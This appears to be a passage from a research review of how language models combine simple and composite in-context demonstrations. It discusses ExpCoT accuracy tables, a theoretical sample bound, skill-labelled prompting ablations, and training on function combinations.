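| DeepSeek 8B | 58.2% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek 70B | 71.3% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| Average of all twelve models | 63.6% | 66.7% | 73.4% |

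ExpCoT does better than plain prompts on every model except Llama2-7B, and better than chain of thought on every model except Llama-3.3-70B. Liu and colleagues also find that, with ExpCoT, most models improve when the prompt contains more simple demonstrations, though a few small ones still do slightly worse.

That reversal is the best evidence for missing step assignment. In a mixture, simple demonstrations only compete with composite ones, so adding them cannot help. Labels that only let the model ignore the simple demonstrations could remove the harm but not produce a benefit, so the models must be getting something useful from those demonstrations.

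The benefit might come only from practice with the format, since every additional demonstration also shows how to lay out three steps. One could check by labelling the steps of the simple demonstrations at random, so that an opposition demonstration sometimes runs from Step2 to Step3. The benefit should remain if it came from the format and largely disappear if it came from the assignment of step labels to tasks.

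Liu and colleagues also prove that correct assignment can make simple demonstrations very useful. Suppose there are H possible operations and a composite task applies T of them in sequence. A suitable learner that uses only c composite demonstrations, without intermediate results, has an error of at most

(T ln H + ln(1/δ)) / c

except with probability δ. If it also knows which step each simple demonstration belongs to, and the composite demonstrations include intermediate results, it can identify the whole sequence once it has

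(ln H + ln(T/δ)) / ε

demonstrations of each step, where any two operations give different answers on more than a share ε of inputs.

With eight operations, two steps and δ = 0.05, the first expression is about 3.6 for two composite demonstrations, which guarantees nothing because an error cannot exceed 1. With 30 simple demonstrations of each step, the second condition holds if every pair of operations differs on more than about 19% of inputs. Opposition and swap differ on nearly all inputs. So in principle the simple demonstrations contain enough information for the task, even when the composite ones do not. The theorem only concerns what some learner could do, and a language model may work quite differently.

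Together, the results favour a combination of two explanations. Simple demonstrations compete with composite ones because they share marks, and models often fail to use the simple ones for the right step. Confusion between simple and composite queries may contribute, since tags help, but a model that could tell them apart might still have both problems. ExpCoT does not show that models can work out for themselves which demonstration belongs to which step, because the person writing the prompt must already know this.

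### Prompts in which separate skills help

Chen and colleagues found that demonstrating basic skills helps when the worked solutions show how to use them. Their format gives each skill a name, a short description and an example. For the task of joining the last letters of several words, one skill puts the words in a list and another gives the last letter of a word. The worked solutions name the skill used in each step. On 12-word problems, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72.5% with chain of thought to 100% with this format.

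They also removed parts of the format on a harder task, in which the model must choose numbers from a list of eight so that no two are neighbours and the sum is as large as possible. Chain of thought is the version without either part here.

| ChatGPT's accuracy | Steps do not name skills | Steps name skills |
|---|---|---|
| No separate list of skills | 72% | 94% |
| Separate list of skills | 82% | 98% |

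Naming the skills in the steps adds 22 points without the list and 16 with it. The list adds 10 points without the names and 4 with them. So most of the benefit comes from linking each step to a skill, as ExpCoT also does.

But the list helps even without those links, whereas unlinked demonstrations usually lower accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Differences between the formats could explain this.

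| Feature | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basic skill | input and output with an invented mark | name, description in words and an example |
| Number | up to 30 demonstrations per skill | a short list of skills |
| Form of the skill examples | same as the query | different from the question |
| Composite demonstration | usually input and final answer only | every step |

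A model is unlikely to mistake a skill description in Chen and colleagues' format for a solved example of the question, but a swap demonstration looks just like a composite query with one mark missing. The difference in results may therefore come from how closely the simple material resembles the query, as well as from the explicit links. ChatGPT is also a different model from those Liu and colleagues tested, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

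A smaller study, Tan's undergraduate thesis *Examining Compositional Behavior in Large Language Models* (2024), avoids some of these differences. Tan named the operations in plain words and added one example of a relevant skill before an example of the main task. One task was to capitalise the words in one list, remove the first word from another and join the two lists. The extra example did not consistently help the Flan-T5 or Llama 2-Chat models, even when they could perform the skill. Unrelated examples sometimes raised accuracy too, so the small changes in accuracy may have had little to do with the skills. Plain words alone don't seem to make a separate example useful, but adding only one example is a weak test.

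### Newer models and training on combinations

In the ExpCoT results table, chain of thought helps the two newer 70-billion-parameter models most, raising Llama-3.3-70B by 15.0 points and DeepSeek 70B by 14.6. The older Llama2-70B falls from 80.8% to 77.6%. Liu and colleagues emphasise that chain of thought may not help, which is true of five of their twelve models but misleading about the newer large ones.

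With chain of thought, Llama-3.3-70B reaches 92.2% even though its prompts contain 60 simple demonstrations and only two composite ones, so the simple demonstrations can be lowering its accuracy by at most about eight points. Step labels do not improve this score further, so the model seems able to find the right operation for each step once it writes the steps down. Its score of 77.2% without chain of thought may reflect the difficulty of doing both steps before writing anything. Liu and colleagues did not test models of the GPT-5 generation, and a result from Mistral-7B is a poor guide to how those models would perform.

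How a model was trained may also matter. Xiong and colleagues trained a small model on prompts that each contained only one task, and it still mixed two tasks in nearly the right proportions when a prompt contained both. Mixing therefore needs no special training, but using simple demonstrations as steps may well need it, since Lee and colleagues' small models learned to do so from prompts that always presented the simple tasks as steps of the composite one.

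An experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suggests that some exposure to combinations in training can change how a model handles new ones. They trained small models to continue sequences of points from sine and cosine curves. One model saw only single curves, while another also saw weighted sums of one pair. Both learned the single curves almost perfectly. On six combinations that neither had seen, the average squared error after more than 30 points was 0.051 for the first model and 0.0017 for the second. In these tests, all the demonstrations in a prompt showed the combined function, so the experiment does not test interference from simple ones.

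A model may also fail at a combination because it has not learned one of the operations. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) tested an experimental model on small coloured grids. The model swapped two colours correctly in 26 of 72 cases, and in none when it also had to move the pattern. It reflected the pattern correctly in all 72 cases, and in 47 when it also had to move the pattern. Only the reflection result points clearly to a difficulty with composition.

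The difficulty with opposites may also lower accuracy on opposition plus swap, but it does not explain why accuracy falls with more demonstrations. More examples of opposites should make the operation easier to learn.
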